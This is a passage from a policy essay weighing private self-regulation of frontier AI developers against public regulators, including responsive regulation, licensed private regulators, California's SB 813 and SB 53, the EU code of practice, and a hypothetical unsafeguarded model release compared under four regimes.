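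A stronger argument for private governance is that companies have technical knowledge regulators lack. Much of what a regulator needs to know about a model is either a trade secret or know-how that only insiders have, and government salaries make it hard to hire those insiders. But public bodies can build expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested GPT-5.5 before launch with OpenAI's cooperation, found a jailbreak that worked on all kinds of requests, and published the result.

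A private body can apply the same rules to a company in every country, whereas a regulator's power is mostly limited to its own jurisdiction. More than 140 jurisdictions now use accounting standards written by a private board in London, but companies follow those standards because governments require them to. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes the same point about finance, where national regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, and countries that ignore the international standards on money laundering risk blacklisting. Without government backing, a private AI body would cover only the developers that wanted to join, which probably excludes Chinese developers.

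Finally, private bodies can act while legislators are deadlocked. *AI and Global Security* (2026) gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which began certifying the safety of products in the 1890s. Certification was voluntary, but building codes, insurers and shops came to require it, so a manufacturer that refused would have struggled to sell its goods. This is the best precedent for a private body influencing companies that never joined it. But building codes are law, and the insurers and shops had no stake in passing a dangerous product, whereas the big cloud providers, which could play the same part in AI, have models of their own.

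### Keeping AI rules away from the president

On 14 September 2026 President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) took this as a warning about public regulators. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, he argued that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet department for AI, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wanted a version of FINRA. The president could fire the official in charge of any of these bodies.

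Gadinis would instead have an independent board write a standard and auditors check that each developer follows it. He thinks companies have already built much of what they need internally. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party confirms that such reviews happen, and he doesn't think a company's structure is enough by itself. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to restrain the company's chief executive and failed.

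His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was a club. Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the accountants replaced the committee with a board whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had one power over the board, which is to veto appointments.

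An AI board built this way would fix one of the FMF's main weaknesses, because developers' employees would have no vote. But the accountants reformed their club because a public agency put pressure on them, and governments made the standards compulsory. An American AI board would need similar backing, and by Gadinis's argument almost any federal agency that provided it would answer to the president. His design would still offer some protection, because an official who can only accept or reject a published standard has less room to punish a particular company than one who rules on each model.

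Political control can also weaken a regulator without destroying the law it enforces. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) reports that under President Reagan, the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had dropped by 1982 to 27% of their 1977 peak. A public backlash followed, and by 1984 enforcement was 30% above the 1977 level. Enforcement could recover so quickly because the statute was still in force. If companies had abandoned a voluntary programme in 1982, officials would have had nothing to enforce two years later. States can also pass their own laws, and the attorneys general of California and New York can enforce them without answering to the president.

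### The case against

The most basic objection is that most of the people who might suffer from an accident don't decide whether to risk it. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million to its developer but adds a 1% chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the public would be better off if the developer waited. But if the developer could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is $20 million, and it gains by releasing early.

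A body of such developers would tend to write rules for the $20 million risk rather than the $100 million one. The companies' shared reputation narrows that gap. Insurance might help too, but insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and the government provides another layer of cover above that.

The public also has no vote in a private body. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has repeatedly criticised this. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) asks how to get AI developers to make decisions in the public interest. Elsewhere he asks whether democratic institutions or the people who hold power over AI will write its rules. "Power does not regulate itself," he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*. In *Trump’s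 ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, he criticised September's White House accord for letting companies decide how much oversight they would have.

Even some of the companies agree in principle. At the G7 summit in June, Sam Altman told heads of government, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." A private body could let outsiders comment on its rules or give them seats, but they would have influence only as long as the companies allowed it. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* suggests a more workable division, in which private organisations supply technical methods and the government decides which risks are acceptable. But technical choices often involve decisions about risk. For example, a team that sets the pass mark on a biology test is also deciding how much danger to tolerate.

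Good contracts could answer some of the other objections, for instance by requiring members to give a year's notice before leaving and to let auditors see their records until then. But contracts don't bind non-members, and a private body can't force a company to produce documents or testimony without going to court. By the time a court orders it, a dangerous model may have been on sale for months. A statute can also help the government get evidence without the company's consent. According to the Governor of California (2025), SB 53 protects whistleblowers who reveal significant health and safety risks from frontier models.

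### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

Ayres, a law professor, and Braithwaite, a criminologist, wanted to end the argument between supporters of strong regulation and supporters of none. Their solution, responsive regulation, lets an industry govern itself as long as it does this well.

The regulator starts with advice and persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves to a warning, then a fine, then perhaps suspension, and it eases off once the company improves. Ayres and Braithwaite picture these steps as a pyramid because the regulator uses the mild measures at the bottom often and the severe ones at the top rarely. They expect persuasion to work better when the penalties at the top are more severe, since a company that could lose its licence has good reason to listen.

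A second pyramid applies to the whole industry, with self-regulation at the bottom and detailed government rules near the top. Between them is "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, and a public authority approves them and enforces them if the company doesn't.

The American state laws on frontier AI resemble this but don't require approval, so a developer can protect itself by promising little. Requiring approval would make that harder, but the state would need experts who could judge each developer's thresholds.

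Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator working closely with an industry may end up serving it, so they proposed giving citizens' groups a formal role as a check. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, writes that without such third parties "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power". In AI, that role could include seeing the same test results as the regulator.

Starting with persuasion suits problems that a regulator can notice and correct before they become disasters. An inspector who finds poor care in a nursing home can give its managers a month to improve. A regulator can't correct a dangerous model this way after its developer has released the weights, because people will already have copies. For the most serious risks, the regulator would need to start with compulsory tests before release and keep persuasion for less serious failings.

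### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private organisations more of the regulator's job. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks that use AI.
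2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that result.
3. Every company the law covers must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators to make sure they are still achieving the result.

An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains that the private regulators could compete by offering a lower price or less disruptive monitoring, but would lose their licences if they offered a lower standard of safety. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would encourage investment in better monitoring technology. They also expect that one private regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a developer might deal with a single organisation instead of a dozen agencies.

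Private governance can stand in for law only if the government can measure the results. The government can count fraudulent transactions, so it would soon notice if a bank's private regulator were too lenient. Catastrophes are too rare to judge regulators this way. If two private regulators each oversee three AI developers for five years and nobody builds a biological weapon, the government has learned almost nothing about which regulator is better. Thomas argues that the government would then have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work. He would prefer a single self-regulatory organization under a public agency.

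Until the government had such tests, developers could look for the most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market mathematically, and its assumptions show how much the scheme depends on the state. It assumes that a single government sets the private regulators' incentives and can make every AI company hire one. The United States doesn't yet have such a system for frontier AI, and no government has one that covers the whole world.

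### What became of California's SB 813

California considered a version of this idea and passed something much weaker. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. In March 2025 the bill would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the later changes. Another version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped both protections, along with a plan for a state AI safety commission.

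Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as verification organisations and how they can lose that status. A verification organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verification organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

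Dropping the legal protection was sensible, because a carelessly issued private certificate could have left victims without compensation. But it also removed the main reason for a developer to seek certification. What remains could still be useful alongside a law that requires audits, such as Illinois's, because officials or customers there could consult California's list to judge whether an auditor is competent.

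### The EU's code of practice

The EU lets developers help with the details of regulation but leaves enforcement to public authorities. Independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose models after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The AI Office enforces the Act against developers whether or not they have signed the code.

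Refusing to sign therefore doesn't free a company from regulation. In July 2025 Meta said it would not sign the code, and xAI agreed only to the chapter on safety and security, but both remained subject to the Act. A company that left the FMF would have no further obligations to it except any it had accepted by contract. Developers can lobby for vague wording in the code, as they can with industry standards. But the AI Office can demand more than a company thinks the wording requires, provided it has enough skilled staff to argue the point.

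### One failed test under four arrangements

A hypothetical case shows the differences. The leading developers have agreed that any model scoring above a certain level on a biology test needs extra safeguards before release. One of them, with annual revenue of $20 billion, has a model that scores above that level. Adding the safeguards would take three months and cost $300 million in lost sales, so the company releases the model without them. The table includes two statutes because they would lead to very different results in this case.

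| Arrangement | Who learns of it | Who can act | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FMF as it is | Other members, if the company tells them | Nobody can order a change | Some goodwill |
| An SRO without public backing | The SRO, from its auditor | The SRO, under its contract with the company | A $100 million deposit and its certificate |
| An SRO under a public agency | The SRO and the agency | The SRO, or the agency if the SRO does nothing | Sales while the model is suspended, plus a fine |
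| A statute: California's SB 53 | The public, if the company's report reveals it, or the state, from a whistleblower | The attorney general, if the company broke the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| A statute: the EU's AI Act | The AI Office, from documents or its own tests | The AI Office | Up to $600 million, and possibly access to the European market |

Under the FMF, the other members might never hear about the score, and if they did, they could do little more than complain.

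An SRO without public backing would probably find out about a risky launch if its contracts gave auditors access. It could keep the company's deposit, but the company would still be $200 million better off than if it had waited. A $400 million deposit would remove that gain, if members agreed to pay it. A company planning another risky launch could also leave the SRO beforehand.

Thomas describes a similar case for an SRO under a public agency. A model that scored above the threshold would need further tests before release. If the developer released it without them, the SRO could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law, and the agency could sue if the SRO failed to act. A suspended model earns nothing, so launching early would bring little benefit. The threat would still work only if officials were willing to carry it out, as the NASD's leniency towards its dealers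 showed.

In California, ignoring an industry test isn't itself illegal. The state would have a case if the company had violated its own published framework or misreported the result, but a $1 million penalty is trivial next to $300 million in sales. A failed test that hurt nobody may not count as an incident the company has to report.

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of global turnover, would be $600 million, twice what the company gained. But if the company thought it had less than an even chance of paying the full amount, it might still take the risk, unless it also feared losing European customers.

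If the developer had never joined the industry body, the first two arrangements would not apply to it. Both statutes would still cover it, as would a supervised SRO with compulsory membership. If the developer had also published the model's weights, a later fine or suspension could not recall the copies. Only a check before release, by someone with the power to block it, could have prevented their spread.
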